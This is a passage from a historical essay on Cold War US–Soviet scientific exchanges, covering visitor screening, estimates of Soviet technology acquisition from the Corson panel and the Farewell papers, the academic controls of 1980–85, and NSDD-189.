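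In 1957, at the FBI's urging, the State Department asked universities to meet the first East European scholars at the airport, record where they lived and report their travel plans. According to Byrnes, who had helped to run the exchanges, the universities emphatically refused and urged the FBI to stay off their campuses. The FBI stopped watching Soviet scholars on campus in August 1958. Byrnes thought the universities' independence essential, but it also meant that a professor might be the only person who knew whether a visitor was keeping to the agreed topic.

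Some professors reported late or not at all. Officials had more influence over visits the government paid for, because they could review the research programme before the visitor came. When the government was not paying, limits on a visitor's access depended even more on his hosts. Deutch and colleagues warned in 1982 that privately sponsored exchanges were increasing.

Deutch and colleagues also wrote that the government had so far denied no visas on the grounds that it expected to lose technology. This is hard to reconcile with Byrnes's account of the State Department refusing scholars in sensitive fields. They may have meant only private exchanges, the subject of that passage, since they acknowledged elsewhere that officials had turned down some programmes.

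East Europeans faced fewer controls than Soviet visitors. By the mid-1970s, American consulates sent their visa applications to Washington for approval only if they worked in science and technology or on military programmes. They could travel within the United States without restriction. There were too many of them, and the FBI had other priorities, so it told its field offices in advance only about those it had identified as having intelligence links. This was a serious gap, since visitors such as Carlucci's Hungarian physicist also passed what they learned to Moscow.

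The United States and the Soviet Union signed the bilateral agreements of 1972 and 1973 before the US government had settled how to review the resulting visits. Each agreement could lead to delegations, symposia, long research stays and exchanges of technology. The science and technology agreement alone soon had about a dozen topics, and one of them, energy, had eight or nine subtopics, each with its own working group.

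The intelligence agencies did not add staff to keep up, and some cut staff. In May 1974 the ad hoc group that proposed COMEX told the United States Intelligence Board that the agencies' contribution would get worse if staffing stayed the same. The group's Defense Department members wanted a major study of how much technology the United States had already lost through the new contacts, but the group had not yet agreed on how to fit it in with other studies under way.

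The Americans running the joint projects often could not judge for themselves which side would gain more. The GAO found that several coordinators did not know the state of Soviet technology in their own field. Those who knew something about it expected both sides to gain equally from four projects and the Soviet side to gain more from another four, much more in two of them.

### Which controls worked

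No one can count the leaks that screening prevented. A scientist the State Department turned away might have learned the same thing from a journal or in a West German laboratory, and American officials would probably never have known. Deutch and colleagues partly credited screening for the limited losses through personal contact. They may have been right, but they also thought it very difficult to trace lost technology to a particular Soviet weapon, so some losses could have gone unnoticed. It is easier to see what each control could do and how Soviet officials got round it.

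Refusing a topic was the strongest control over long stays, because a visitor who worked in a laboratory for a year could pick up know-how no matter how carefully officials planned his trips. For several years, the Soviet ministry nominated people in fields such as high-speed gas dynamics, high-energy physics, computing and miniature microwave electronics, and the State Department and the universities agreed to keep many of them out. The repeated nominations suggest that Moscow had not found a full substitute for these visits, although the ministry may also have been resubmitting an old list out of habit. But a refusal worked only if reviewers could recognise the subject when it was proposed again under another name, and they had missed the blocked metals research when it returned as corrosion.

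Changing an itinerary suited short tours better. The exchange could still go ahead, and hosts were less upset than by a refusal, which is presumably why COMEX recommended it so often. But officials needed time to check each site, and a late request like the Long Island watch delegation's left them almost none. At a conference, a visitor could also meet people whose laboratories he was not allowed to enter.

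The State Department could refuse a visit on grounds of reciprocity, without proving that the visit would give away a secret. In the first year of the student exchange, a Soviet physicist came to work on high-energy physics at a University of California laboratory. The next year Moscow refused a visa to a young scientist from that laboratory who wanted to work in the same field. In August 1961 the State Department offered to accept more Soviet nominees if the Soviet ministry would place as many Americans. The ministry did not reply, so the department kept refusing the additional nominees, with the universities' full support.

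This worked because the department could act before the next visitor came. A bargain was harder to enforce once the American side had delivered its share. According to Carlucci, the United States supplied a large magnet, details of an experimental generator, and much other information under the bilateral energy agreement. The Soviet side never sent the data it had promised on geothermal energy and energy forecasting, and the Department of Energy cut back its participation.

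Comparing all the requests in one place was probably the most useful of these controls for the effort involved. It took little work, and in 1962 it revealed a pattern that no single host could have seen. But it depended on the requests reaching the same office. By about 1965 there were so many visitors that the State Department stopped publishing its regular status report on exchanges. In the 1970s a Soviet specialist might come through IREX, the interacademy exchange, one of the new working groups, or an agreement that an American company had signed directly with the GKNT. Until 1979 the law did not require the company to tell the Commerce Department that such an agreement existed.

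## How much technology leaked through exchanges

Exchanges probably supplied only a small part of the Western technology that the Soviet military found useful. The evidence comes mainly from the Corson panel, which questioned American intelligence officials in 1982 about technology leaving the United States, and from figures the Pentagon published in 1985, based on Soviet records of the technology Moscow had obtained. Neither inquiry measured the exchanges directly, so any estimate has to combine figures that officials compiled for other purposes.

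### What the Corson panel found in 1982

The National Academies panel heard secret briefings from the CIA, the FBI, the Defense Intelligence Agency and the Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee, a new body that pooled the agencies' work. Deutch and colleagues, who formed the panel's intelligence group, then saw more sensitive material. They concluded that the Soviet Union had obtained a substantial amount of American technology with direct military uses, but that universities and open scientific communication appeared to be "a very small part" of the problem. They reported a strong consensus on this point.

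The only numbers came from Admiral Bobby Inman, the CIA's deputy director. In May 1982 he told a Senate subcommittee that Soviet and East European intelligence services had been involved in acquiring an estimated 70 percent of the militarily useful technology obtained from the West. He attributed most of the rest to legal purchases and open publications, and a very small percentage to scientists and students. The subpanel agreed with Inman but published no calculation of its own.

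The 70 percent covers everything the intelligence services collected, openly as well as secretly. It could include whatever a KGB officer sent home during a year as an exchange scholar in an American laboratory.

The panel acknowledged how little anyone knew about leaks. It divided a leak into four steps: an adversary tries to get information, gets it, absorbs it into its own technology, and becomes militarily stronger as a result. American officials knew a good deal about the first step and much less about the last two. They had documented some serious losses, none of which involved open scientific communication. To measure how much leaked through any one channel, analysts would have had to trace many pieces of information from an American source to a Soviet weapon. The Technology Transfer Intelligence Committee had received this job only in late 1981 and was still gathering incidents, which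 it had not yet sorted by source.

The agencies had also put most of their effort into espionage and illegal trade, where they expected the largest losses. COMEX, however, had been assessing visitors from communist countries for years. It mainly judged visits in advance, so the agencies knew more about what a Soviet physicist had asked to see than about what he had learned.

### What the Soviet records added

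The Farewell papers filled part of this gap by showing American analysts which requests the collectors had met, which results the ministries valued and which agency got the credit. A senior French counterintelligence official, writing as Henri Regnard, outlined the system in a French journal in 1983, according to the National Academies' *Evidence on the Technology Transfer Problem* (1987). The Pentagon released far more detail in 1985, though it published totals and examples rather than the documents.

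The US Department of Defense gave two sets of shares for the late 1970s and early 1980s, one for all the requirements that collectors had fully met and the other for only the acquisitions that Soviet officials judged most significant for military research.

| Collectors | Share of all requirements fully met | Share of the most significant |
|---|---|---|
| KGB, GRU and East European services | 60 to 70 percent | About 90 percent |
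| GKNT, Academy of Sciences and State Committee for Foreign Economic Relations | About 20 percent | About 5 percent |
| Ministry of Foreign Trade | About 15 percent | About 9 percent |

The shares overlap because several agencies could help meet the same requirement. The collectors in the middle row are the closest thing to an exchange channel in the Soviet accounts. They worked mostly in the open, among scientists and at academic and business conferences, and the VPK sometimes gave them a task jointly with the KGB. Pentagon analysts were surprised that they ranked third. But much of what they supplied seems to have had secondary value, since their share of the most significant items was only a quarter of their share of the total.

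### Nine to eighteen important items

During the five-year plan of 1976–80, the collectors fully met a little over 3,500 requirements. Soviet officials rated 5 to 10 percent of these, or 175 to 350, as the most significant. If the three overt collectors supplied 5 percent of that group, that would be roughly 9 to 18 important items in five years, or two to four a year.

The same three collectors met about 700 requirements altogether, so only one in every 40 to 80 of these was in the top group. An item from the intelligence services was five or six times as likely to be in that group.

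The calculation assumes that the 5 percent share applies to requirements met in those five years, but the Pentagon gave that figure for a selected set of several hundred acquisitions over a slightly different period. The result therefore shows only the rough scale, which is tens of important items at most from these collectors, compared with a few hundred from the intelligence services.

According to the Pentagon, the three collectors obtained information on composite materials for missiles, acoustic data for low-frequency submarine sonars, and control designs for machines that measure weapon parts, among other things. In a separate list of about thirty notable acquisitions, it credited them with only two: a powerful acoustic vibrator, useful for sonar, and a high-accuracy measuring machine, which they obtained with the Ministry of Foreign Trade. Both were equipment, and they probably reached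 Moscow through purchases rather than through visiting scholars.

### Why the true number could be lower or higher

Nine to eighteen important items could easily be too high a figure for the American exchanges. The three collectors worked all over the world, and they could buy equipment, attend trade meetings and order publications without sending anyone to an American laboratory. About 60 percent of the most significant acquisitions were of American origin, and some of those came from third countries. If the same proportion held for these collectors, five to eleven of their important items were American. Exchange visits to the United States may have produced almost none of them.

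The estimate could also be too low, because the Soviet accounts credited items to agencies without recording how each was obtained. The KGB would be credited with anything its officers learned under academic cover, and an East European service with a report from a scientist like Carlucci's Hungarian physicist. The KGB and GRU were credited with the conference material. The intelligence services supplied about 160 to 315 of the most significant items. If one in twenty of those came from academic visitors, the estimate would rise by 8 to 16 items, roughly doubling it. Nobody has published evidence of the real proportion.

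The VPK's counts also leave out know-how. They cover documents and samples, which a clerk could log and a ministry could evaluate. A metallurgist who came home knowing how to stop an alloy from cracking might have helped a Soviet factory without meeting any requirement on the VPK's list.

The VPK list also left out a great deal of trade, in which exchange scholars had no obvious part. A second Soviet programme bought Western manufacturing equipment in bulk, often illegally, through brokers and dummy companies. The West German trader Richard Mueller at one time had more than 75 firms for this purpose. The Pentagon counted more than 2,500 major pieces of microelectronics manufacturing equipment that the Soviet Union had acquired in about ten years. It thought that the illegal bulk trade was probably worth far more than everything the VPK's collectors obtained. Exchanges therefore made up a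 smaller share of the whole leak than of the VPK's part of it.

### How far to trust the figures

Soviet officials had reasons to exaggerate, which matters most for their claims of money saved. Converting those sums into dollars adds further error. *Pentagon sheds light on how West's technology ends up in Soviet weapons* (Grier, 1985) cites a congressional source who warned that the true dollar value might be much less than the Pentagon's figure.

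The collectors' shares are probably more reliable, because they do not depend on ruble figures and because the ministries that used the material, rather than the collectors, judged its significance. General exaggeration would raise every agency's totals without changing the shares much. A bias towards the KGB and GRU would change them, and Soviet officials may have seen secret documents as more valuable than scientists' trip reports. But the bias would have to be very large to reduce a major share to 5 percent.

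The Pentagon had a reason to make the losses look large. It released the report during a long feud between officials who wanted tighter export controls, led by Assistant Defense Secretary Richard Perle, and the Commerce Department, which thought the controls would cost more in lost trade than they were worth. The Pentagon was also trying to show that universities were a target. It printed a map of American campuses that Soviet officials had named, and it pointed to the loose match between Soviet needs and visitors' backgrounds. The 5 percent share weakened that part of its case, which makes the figure more credible than if it had helped.

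The Corson panel leaned the other way. Corson was a former president of Cornell University, and several members held university posts that tighter controls would have affected. Some had also served in government. John Deutch, for instance, was dean of science at MIT and a former under secretary of energy, according to the National Academies. This mix of backgrounds may have kept the panel from simply defending the universities, but the panel depended on what the agencies chose to show it.

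The two inquiries reported similar shares for the intelligence services, about 70 percent in 1982 and 60 to 70 percent in 1985, but these figures may have the same origin and so may not independently confirm each other. Vetrov's papers had reached the West by 1981, so Inman could have taken his estimate from them. The subpanel itself probably did not see the details of the papers. The VPK's annual evaluations recorded what became of collected material in the Soviet Union, and the subpanel had no useful data on this.

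### The reports of 1987 and 1991

Two later panels reviewed classified evidence for the National Academies to advise on export controls. The 1987 panel reported that senior Western intelligence officials ranked espionage as the most valuable channel for the Soviet military, followed by diversion (the illegal shipment of controlled goods to a forbidden buyer) and then by technology not subject to export controls. The panel believed that spies had caused many of the worst losses, including the radar that lets a fighter find and attack aircraft flying below it.

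In 1991, the second panel reported in the National Academies' *Evidence on the Acquisition of Sensitive Western Technology* that by 1990 diversions and legal sales in third countries accounted for most successful acquisitions. The most damaging illegal sale it described was of precision milling machines from Toshiba Machine of Japan, with controls from the Norwegian firm Kongsberg. Soviet factories used the machines to make quieter propellers, which made submarines much harder for the United States to track.

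Neither panel listed scientific exchanges among the main channels. This fits the earlier findings, but the panels' reports are better evidence that theft and trade were large channels than that exchanges were a small one. Both panels were studying goods and technical data that governments could license, so laboratory conversations were at the edge of their subject. The 1987 panel also relied on the Farewell papers, and the 1991 panel noted that no comparable unclassified source had appeared since.

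The Pentagon had commissioned a study to estimate the total that leaked technology had saved the Soviet Union on research and the amount the West had to spend in response. The 1987 panel and other experts it consulted found both the study's method and its conclusions unconvincing.

### What Soviet industry could use

Acquiring a technology did little for Soviet military strength unless a factory or design bureau could use it. The Corson panel called the evidence on whether they could "fragmentary and conflicting." Weapon designers' caution and secrecy between institutes made it harder, but the military had first claim on money, people and equipment, and might have been able to overcome these obstacles.

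The Pentagon thought in 1985 that the Soviet Union absorbed Western technology far better than anyone had realised. It calculated that more than 5,000 Soviet military research projects a year benefited from it in the early 1980s. Western material changed the technical approach or improved manufacturing in about a hundred of these projects a year. It led to several hundred new projects, allowed more than a thousand to shorten or skip a stage, and raised the technical level of several thousand others already under way.

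Two years later the National Academies panel was much less impressed. It judged that the Soviet Union was on average 5 to 10 years behind the West in most dual-use technology and did not appear to be catching up. American companies had found that even their own foreign subsidiaries, given every manufacturing detail, needed time and great care to duplicate a product. Soviet engineers usually had much less help. The panel thought copying might even have preserved or widened the gap, because it tied Soviet industry to Western equipment that was already going out of date.

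In *Control of Soviet access to computer technology* (1985), the American computer scientist John McCarthy pointed out that Soviet engineers had copied IBM and Digital Equipment machines so that they could run foreign software. The copies had to be exact, because if a computer differed slightly from the original, its users could not easily tell whether a fault lay in the program or in the machine. The engineers also needed each new version as it came out. McCarthy thought that general principles were still useful but that precise copies were becoming more valuable. A visiting scientist could more easily learn the principles than bring home an exact copy.

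Pentagon tables do not show the Soviet Union generally catching up in the following years. The Pentagon rated the United States ahead in 13 of 20 military technology areas in 1986 and 15 of 20 in 1990, according to the National Academies, although by 1990 the Soviet Union had taken the lead in two. This does not prove that the acquisitions failed, because the Soviet Union might have fallen further behind without them. The Pentagon believed that bulk purchases had cut the Western lead in microelectronics from 10 or 12 years in the mid-1970s to between four and six by 1985. Many Soviet weapons in service were as modern as Western ones, partly because Western forces also used technology that lagged behind the commercial market.

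### Screening, harmless topics or poor absorption

Exchanges contributed little, possibly because American reviewers kept visitors away from the valuable work, because the visitors studied subjects of little use to a weapons designer, or because the Soviet system wasted what they learned.

Screening probably helped, as Deutch and colleagues believed. But if it had been the main limit on losses, they should have grown in the 1970s, when visits multiplied and the agencies' staff did not. No one recorded such a rise, but no one had a way to measure it. A comparison with France is slightly more informative. The Director of Central Intelligence's *Potential for the Transfer of US Space Technology to the Soviet Union* (1984) described more than 75 Franco-Soviet space projects over two decades. One gave Soviet researchers the components of PIRAMIG, an imaging system used on the Salyut-7 space station.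 Closer cooperation on hardware could evidently transfer more technology than a typical American fellowship did, which supports restricting what partners build together.

Companies and government agencies held most of the hardware, test results and engineering documents that the Soviet Military-Industrial Commission (VPK) wanted. Most of the acquisitions that Soviet officials rated highest were probably under Western controls, so an ordinary university laboratory would not have had them. American universities did some applied work that the VPK wanted, but much of what they offered was basic research, which takes longer to become useful and which Soviet scientists could often learn elsewhere.

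Some universities had much closer ties to weapons work than others. Among the hundred largest American defence contractors of 1983, MIT ranked 71st by the value of its contracts but 13th by how often Soviet officials named it as a source of technology. The argument that exchanges dealt with harmless topics is weak for a university like MIT, where screening by laboratory or subject would have mattered more.

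Soviet difficulty in absorbing technology cannot by itself explain the exchanges' small share, because it would also have reduced the value of stolen documents and smuggled machines. It probably reduced the value of visitors' knowledge more, since a factory could use an American chip tester at once, while a returning scientist still had to win a ministry's support and find the instruments. Soviet projects also used a much larger share of the equipment they received than of the documents, which suggests that information was harder to use. Visitors' know-how may have been used more than documents were, because it came with a person who understood it, but nobody measured how much of it was used.

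Of the three, the choice of topics seems to have mattered most for the exchanges as a whole. Screening may have been decisive in the few visits that came close to military work.

### The case for alarm

Many officials thought findings like the Corson panel's missed the danger. Carlucci described the exchanges as part of a "highly orchestrated, centrally directed effort" to gather military technology. In a speech that the National Academies quoted, Lawrence Brady, an assistant secretary of commerce, compared the KGB's network to a gigantic vacuum cleaner and complained that academics wanted government to leave them alone. In July 1982 the Congressional Research Service's *Technology Transfer and National Security Issues* summarised for Congress the CIA's view that Soviet-bloc intelligence had acquired enough American technology to pose a significant threat to national security.

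The Farewell papers proved these officials largely right about the Soviet effort, which was centrally run, planned and expensive. When the Pentagon released its report in 1985, Perle said that the investment was "vastly greater than was previously believed", and his critics had little reason to doubt it. Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger said that the West was subsidising the Soviet military buildup. But both men were describing the whole programme, most of which did not involve visiting scholars, and their evidence for its size does not show that exchanges were a large part of it.

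The Corson panel advised Americans to assume that almost all Soviet technical visitors had instructions about what to acquire, and it accepted that a significant fraction probably had intelligence roles. The disagreement was over how much technology these visitors obtained.

Carlucci's side had a good reason to distrust the lack of visible results, because the Corson panel was looking for the effects of the 1970s exchanges before many of them could have shown up. The Director of Central Intelligence estimated that a new technology routinely took 5 to 10 years to go from a Soviet collector to a weapon in service, although it sometimes took only two or three. Anything Gubin learned in 1976–77 might therefore not have appeared in a weapon until 1982, or perhaps 1987.

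Visits by senior Soviet scientists also became riskier than they had been in 1960, because the Soviet Academy, which sent them to the United States, was doing more military work. Alexander reported that almost half of the Academy's research institutes seemed to have taken part in such work, according to counts based on the accounts of émigré scientists. The institutes' support for the military had grown several times over since the 1960s. The military's own institutes and design bureaus still did about ten times as much, and Academy scientists mostly helped before the formal design of a weapon began.

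American experience gives some support to the idea that open science can have military value. In the 1970s, American researchers learned from published Soviet papers about the radio-frequency quadrupole, a device that helps focus certain particle beams. Officials running the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile defence programme, told Grier that they were quite proud of what they had learned this way. Articles on such subjects later disappeared from Soviet journals, apparently because Moscow had decided that it was giving too much away.

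In a joint assessment in 1984, the intelligence agencies were more concerned about exchanges than the subpanel had been. The Director of Central Intelligence called scientific cooperation with the West a "significant source" of technology and wrote that Moscow used all Soviet and East European technical delegations to collect intelligence. Exchanges could still have accounted for a very small share of the technology leaked, since even a few percent of such a large flow could include something important. The assessment covered only space technology, however, and it ranked open publications as the largest and most important source of American space technology. Its most striking example was the heating data from two space shuttle flights, which Soviet researchers could get without visiting anyone because the United States released it to the public in June 1982. NASA estimated that the data could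 save them the equivalent of $750 million.

Intelligence officials also predicted that the universities' share would grow. They expected Soviet collectors to turn to campuses as Western governments closed other routes, and they saw American universities doing more process research that industry could use. The Corson panel declined to make a forecast, noting that the West was still a long way from closing the other routes and that the Soviet Union could get much of the same basic science from other countries. Events supported the panel at least on the first point, since Soviet buyers were still getting most of what they wanted through diversion and ordinary trade at the end of the decade.

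## The tighter controls of 1980 to 1985 and their costs

In 1980 the United States began to tighten its controls on scientific contact with the Soviet bloc, although exchanges and open science seem to have supplied little of the technology the Soviets obtained. This was partly a protest against the invasion of Afghanistan and Sakharov's banishment. In late January two members of Congress, George Brown and Harold Hollenbeck, proposed a one-year halt to official and non-essential visits by Soviet scientists. Brown's opening statement at a hearing on 31 January, printed in U.S. Congress' *The Helsinki Forum and East-West Scientific Exchange* (1980), was about Sakharov and Afghanistan rather than leaks of technology.

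Export officials had a different worry, and the Corson panel's report for the National Academies described four trends behind it. America's lead in military technology seemed to be shrinking, weapons depended more directly on current research, more of that research had civilian uses and so lay outside the government's control, and détente had opened many new channels. Bucy's task force had already urged Washington to control manufacturing know-how rather than products. In 1979 Congress told the Pentagon to draw up a Militarily Critical Technologies List. The list ran to about 700 pages and was at least partly secret, so scientists could break rules they were not allowed to read.

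Existing law let officials restrict exchanges at conferences and on campuses. The Commerce Department's export regulations covered dual-use technology and the State Department's covered arms, and both applied to conversations as well as goods. Officials could also refuse a visa, attach conditions to a visit or write limits into a research contract. Phillips recounts that President Reagan let the agreements with Moscow on science and technology, space and energy lapse after the Polish government imposed martial law in December 1981.

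### The bubble-memory conference, 1980

In February 1980 the American Vacuum Society was about to hold an international meeting on magnetic bubble memory, the subject that had interested Carlucci's Hungarian physicist. Five days before it opened, the Commerce Department told the organisers that talking to foreigners about technical data counted as exporting it. Every talk might therefore need a licence, and organisers and speakers could face heavy fines or up to ten years in prison, according to Physics Today's *FBI upsets AVS by arresting East German at meeting*. The society withdrew its invitations to scientists from the Soviet Union, Hungary, Poland and China. The other foreigners had to promise in writing not to "re-export" what they heard.

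That same month the State Department refused visas to eight Soviet scientists who had planned to attend a much larger meeting on laser fusion, according to Wallerstein's paper for the Corson panel, *The Historical Context of National Security Concerns About Science and Technology*.

The Vacuum Society then tried to change the rules. Commerce treated a meeting as open, and so exempt, if anyone could attend and the material was or soon would be published. The society wanted to exempt any meeting open to the public, whether or not it published the proceedings. It argued that speakers from industry seldom gave away manufacturing details, because their employers wanted to keep them secret. John Vossen, a past president, told Physics Today that if societies had to act as "cops and censors", the meetings would dry up. In autumn 1980 FBI agents questioned the organisers of the society's national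 symposium to find out whether it was open. The symposium went ahead because it was one of the few meetings whose proceedings the society published. The Commerce test had some logic, since Soviet libraries could not later buy talks that were never published.

In November 1983 the FBI arrested an East German physicist, Alfred Zehe, at another of the society's meetings, where six agents had registered under false names. The FBI accused Zehe of evaluating secret Navy documents that a double agent had been passing to East German officials, mostly in Mexico City. Nobody could recall whether he had attended any of the talks. If the charges were accurate, barring him from the conference would not have protected any secrets. Reporters still asked the society's president why it had not screened attendees.

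### The letter to Minnesota, 1981

On 30 September 1981 Keith Powell, an exchanges officer at the State Department, wrote to W. R. Franta, a computer scientist at the University of Minnesota, about Qi Yulu, a visiting Chinese scholar. The National Academies later published the correspondence. Powell wrote that government reviewers were worried about losing software technology with military uses. He suggested that Qi mainly take courses, do as little applied research as possible and see no government-funded work that was unpublished or classified. Powell also said that Qi should not see source code or design data for computer hardware, and he wanted to know in advance about any visit to an industrial or research facility.

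The university's president, C. Peter Magrath, replied on Franta's behalf. He wrote that Minnesota did no classified research but had unpublished government-funded research all over the campus, and that Powell's terms would keep Qi away from all of it. He took the travel clause to mean "confining him to the student union or contacting you several times a day".

Powell replied that Magrath had misunderstood. He said he had meant the limits as interim suggestions until Franta told him more, and that the Chinese visitors were responsible for reporting their travel. He had also rewritten his office's standard letter. Magrath still refused. He pointed out that the first letter had not mentioned that Franta was free to decline, and that federal and state laws protected scholars' privacy. He asked Powell to put future requests in writing and send him a copy, so that the university could take legal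 advice.

By December, the State Department had obtained neither the restrictions nor the information it wanted. Powell's underlying question, whether the export rules covered what Qi would be doing, was fair, and Franta could probably have answered it in a page. But the letter was hard to reconcile with the government's policy of encouraging Chinese students to come to the United States, where about 6,000 were living by 1982. The National Academies' *Improving the Current System*, by the Corson panel, found little danger that China would work with Soviet intelligence and recommended lighter procedures.

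### Umnov and the universities, 1981–82

Nikolay Umnov, a Soviet robotics specialist, was due to visit Stanford, Wisconsin, Ohio State and Auburn for three months on the interacademy exchange. In December 1981 the National Academy of Sciences relayed the State Department's terms. Umnov could discuss the mechanical theory of how robots move, but he could not see unpublished work, control units, programming techniques or factories.

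AP's *Universities Rebuff State Department Restrictions on Soviet Visitor* (1982) reported that Stanford refused. Its vice-provost, Gerald Lieberman, wrote that thousands of visiting scholars moved freely around campus each year, and that policing one of them would disrupt research. Wisconsin then withdrew too. At Ohio State, where Umnov was to spend six weeks, Robert McGhee offered to accept the restrictions for two or three days at most.

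In February the State Department offered softer terms. Umnov could see any research meant for publication or for academic lectures and seminars, but could not visit companies. Stanford accepted these terms, according to Senger's *State Dept.'s Restrictions Hinder Visit by Scientist*. The department then refused Umnov a visa, Ackland and Atlas (1982) reported in the Chicago Tribune article *U.S. Effort to Protect Research May Kill It Off, Scientists Fear*. Wallerstein wrote that the two sides could not find a compromise, but Stanford had agreed to the compromise offered in February.

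Bernard Roth, who would have been Umnov's host at Stanford, said that Americans who knew about robotics had learned it from the Russians, and that no one would win a war with such machines. John McCarthy, the computer scientist who later wrote about Soviet copies of American machines, disagreed in comments saved with the AP story. He thought robots had military uses and that Soviet work was mostly behind, except on walking machines. He also thought the restrictions were workable, because a university could leave a few laboratories off a visitor's schedule and tell the people who ran them. He acknowledged that someone might still reveal everything in the coffee shop, but thought the State Department would probably be satisfied. If he was right about the walking machines, the first set of terms had limited Umnov to the subject on which Americans had most to learn from him, and refusing the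 visa lost them that chance as well.

MIT rejected the State Department's terms for another interacademy visitor, Mikhail Gololobov. The department wanted his hosts to keep him away from genetic engineering and from research on nutrition and food supplements. MIT's provost, Francis Low, replied that the university could neither accept nor enforce such restrictions. Little was at stake in practice, because Gololobov was by then due to spend his whole three months at Purdue and would go to MIT only if he stayed longer, according to the letters published by the National Academies.

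### The San Diego papers, 1982

In August 1982 the Society of Photo-Optical Instrumentation Engineers held a large symposium in San Diego. The night before, the Commerce Department telegraphed the organisers that some talks might break the export rules. In the morning, Pentagon officials called authors to a hotel room and asked whether the Defense Department had sponsored their work and whether they had cleared their papers. *Stifling scientific communications to protect US technology*, in Physics Today, reports one engineer's account that the officials never asked for a withdrawal, but that the thought of the penalties was enough. Hajime Sakai, a physicist at the University of Massachusetts, however, said that officials ordered him at the last minute not to present two papers.

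Ackland and Atlas reported that more than 90 of some 500 papers were withdrawn, while Physics Today later reported more than 150 of 626. By these counts, the meeting lost about a fifth to a quarter of its programme.

The Pentagon said it acted because four Soviet scientists were attending and most of the withdrawn papers fell under the arms regulations. It blamed contractors for submitting papers for review only two or three weeks beforehand. Stephen Bryen, a deputy assistant secretary of defense, said the action had averted a "significant security disaster". At least one paper had a clear military use. It dealt with small adjustable mirrors for a system that would send laser signals by satellite to submerged submarines, according to a Science News report in the same CIA file as Ackland and Atlas's article. But Sakai said everything in his papers was in the open literature or came from his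 own experiment.

Six months later Physics Today reported that many of the papers would probably be cleared after all and appear in the published proceedings. Some authors may have revised their papers first, but a paper the Pentagon could clear so soon is unlikely to have threatened a disaster in August.

The episode affected other meetings. Two professional societies had scheduled three speakers on military uses of optical fibres for a conference in New Orleans in February 1983. After an Army office labelled one paper sensitive, its author withdrew it. The other two speakers also withdrew, and the organisers cancelled the session. In the exhibition hall, Hughes Aircraft displayed a fibre system that could guide an anti-tank missile, and the Army office did not object.

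### The Corson panel's remedy

The Corson panel reported a few weeks after San Diego. Its central recommendation, in the summary that the National Academies published, was that the government should not restrict access to university research, or communication about it, unless the technology met all four of these conditions:

1. The technology is developing rapidly, and basic science soon leads to applications.
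2. It has identifiable direct military uses, or it is dual-use and involves production techniques.
3. Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
4. The United States is the only source of information about it, or any other source is a friendly country with equally secure controls.

A subject that failed any one condition was left completely unrestricted. Food supplements would presumably have failed the second, and walking robots might well have failed the fourth. The panel's example of research that could meet all four was work on large-scale integrated circuits, where campus research was expected to merge with manufacturing.

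The panel thought officials should consider classifying government-funded research that would demonstrably lead to military products within a short time. That left a small "gray area" of research that met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. The panel allowed written agreements for this research, with at most two restrictions.

An agreement could bar citizens of designated countries from working directly on a government-funded project, but not from entering buildings or taking courses. The government could ask a university to report any attempt it learned of to join such a project, but could not ask it to watch anyone.

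An agreement could also require authors to send certain manuscripts to the funding agency and the publisher at the same time. The agency then had 60 days to ask for changes, but the university kept the right to publish. The panel wanted the government to regularly count all such restrictions and never to apply the export regulations to this kind of research. Under these rules Powell might have been able to keep Qi off a particular project, but he could not have asked Franta to report Qi's trips.

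The third and fourth conditions required knowledge that the government often lacked. The panel itself found that the intelligence agencies had too few people who could compare American and Soviet work in a given field, and that refusing would be the safest choice for an official in doubt. The third condition also missed some real risks because it covered only the "near term." New technology was often slow to reach Soviet weapons, so a visitor could learn something important that did not meet the condition.

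The panel accepted such risks because it preferred "security by accomplishment" to security by secrecy. It reasoned that controls could not protect information for long, because the Soviet Union was working to acquire it and had many other routes to it, some outside American jurisdiction. The panel thought the United States would stay ahead mainly by producing new results faster. Controls could slow that work by cutting researchers off from criticism and from findings in neighbouring fields, and by making it harder for universities to train people.

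The argument depends on how much the controls would slow American work compared with how long they would delay Soviet work, and the panel had no measurement of either. Robert Park of the American Physical Society later offered Soviet electronics as a warning, testifying that the field had never fully recovered from an official decision to favour germanium over silicon, which he thought free discussion would have corrected (Raloff, 1986, *Controls on Sensitive Research*). His example is better evidence against suppressing debate at home than against excluding four foreigners from a conference.

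The panel also considered whether voluntary review could replace regulation. The National Security Agency, which makes and breaks codes, had worried that academic papers on cryptography might violate the arms export law. After years of dispute, the agency and academics began testing a system in which the agency invited authors to submit papers before publication. An author who disagreed with the agency's comments could appeal to a committee of five, two appointed by the agency and three by the president's science adviser.

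The panel doubted that this would work in many other fields. Cryptography was a small field whose researchers could see the military importance of their own results, and the agency had experts good enough to avoid needless objections. Optics was much larger, with 626 papers at a single meeting.

### NSDD-189

The government took three years to settle on a policy for unclassified research. A White House working group met up to three times a week in early 1983, wrote seven drafts without reaching full agreement and disbanded. That April a forum of university presidents and Pentagon officials endorsed a report that recommended following the Corson panel's principles, according to Physics Today.

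On 21 September 1985, the month the Pentagon published its account of Soviet collection, Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189. The directive made it policy to keep the products of fundamental research unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security required control of federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories, agencies were to use classification, and to decide before awarding a grant whether to classify the work. They could not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. statutes". The directive defined fundamental research as basic and applied work whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share, excluding proprietary research and industrial development, design and production.

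On paper this was more liberal than the Corson panel's scheme, because it left no middle category between open and classified. But the export laws were themselves statutes, and Stephen Gould of the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) pointed out, in an article that Raloff quotes, that officials could still use the arms export law against unclassified research. Officials also had to agree on which research counted as fundamental, and a security official at the Department of Energy thought at least ten definitions were circulating there.

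The Pentagon's approach was clearer. It generally left unclassified basic research unrestricted, along with most of the next stage of research at universities, unless the contract stated otherwise at signing. The Air Force asked authors only for a copy of each paper when they submitted it to a journal, and one official told Raloff that "all we can do is comment."

The exception for statutes mattered in 1999, when Congress moved some research from the Commerce Department's rules, which exempted fundamental research, to the State Department's stricter arms rules. Stanford News described the result as a direct conflict with the university's policy of openness. The directive appears to have remained in force into 2025. No president had publicly withdrawn it by then, and universities still relied on its definition.

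### What the controls cost

The US government did not know how much harm its controls did. The Corson panel found that no agency was responsible for collecting data on this, and that agencies had not kept adequate records of how many visits they disallowed or how often they applied export rules to research. The evidence of harm comes from individual incidents and one small survey.

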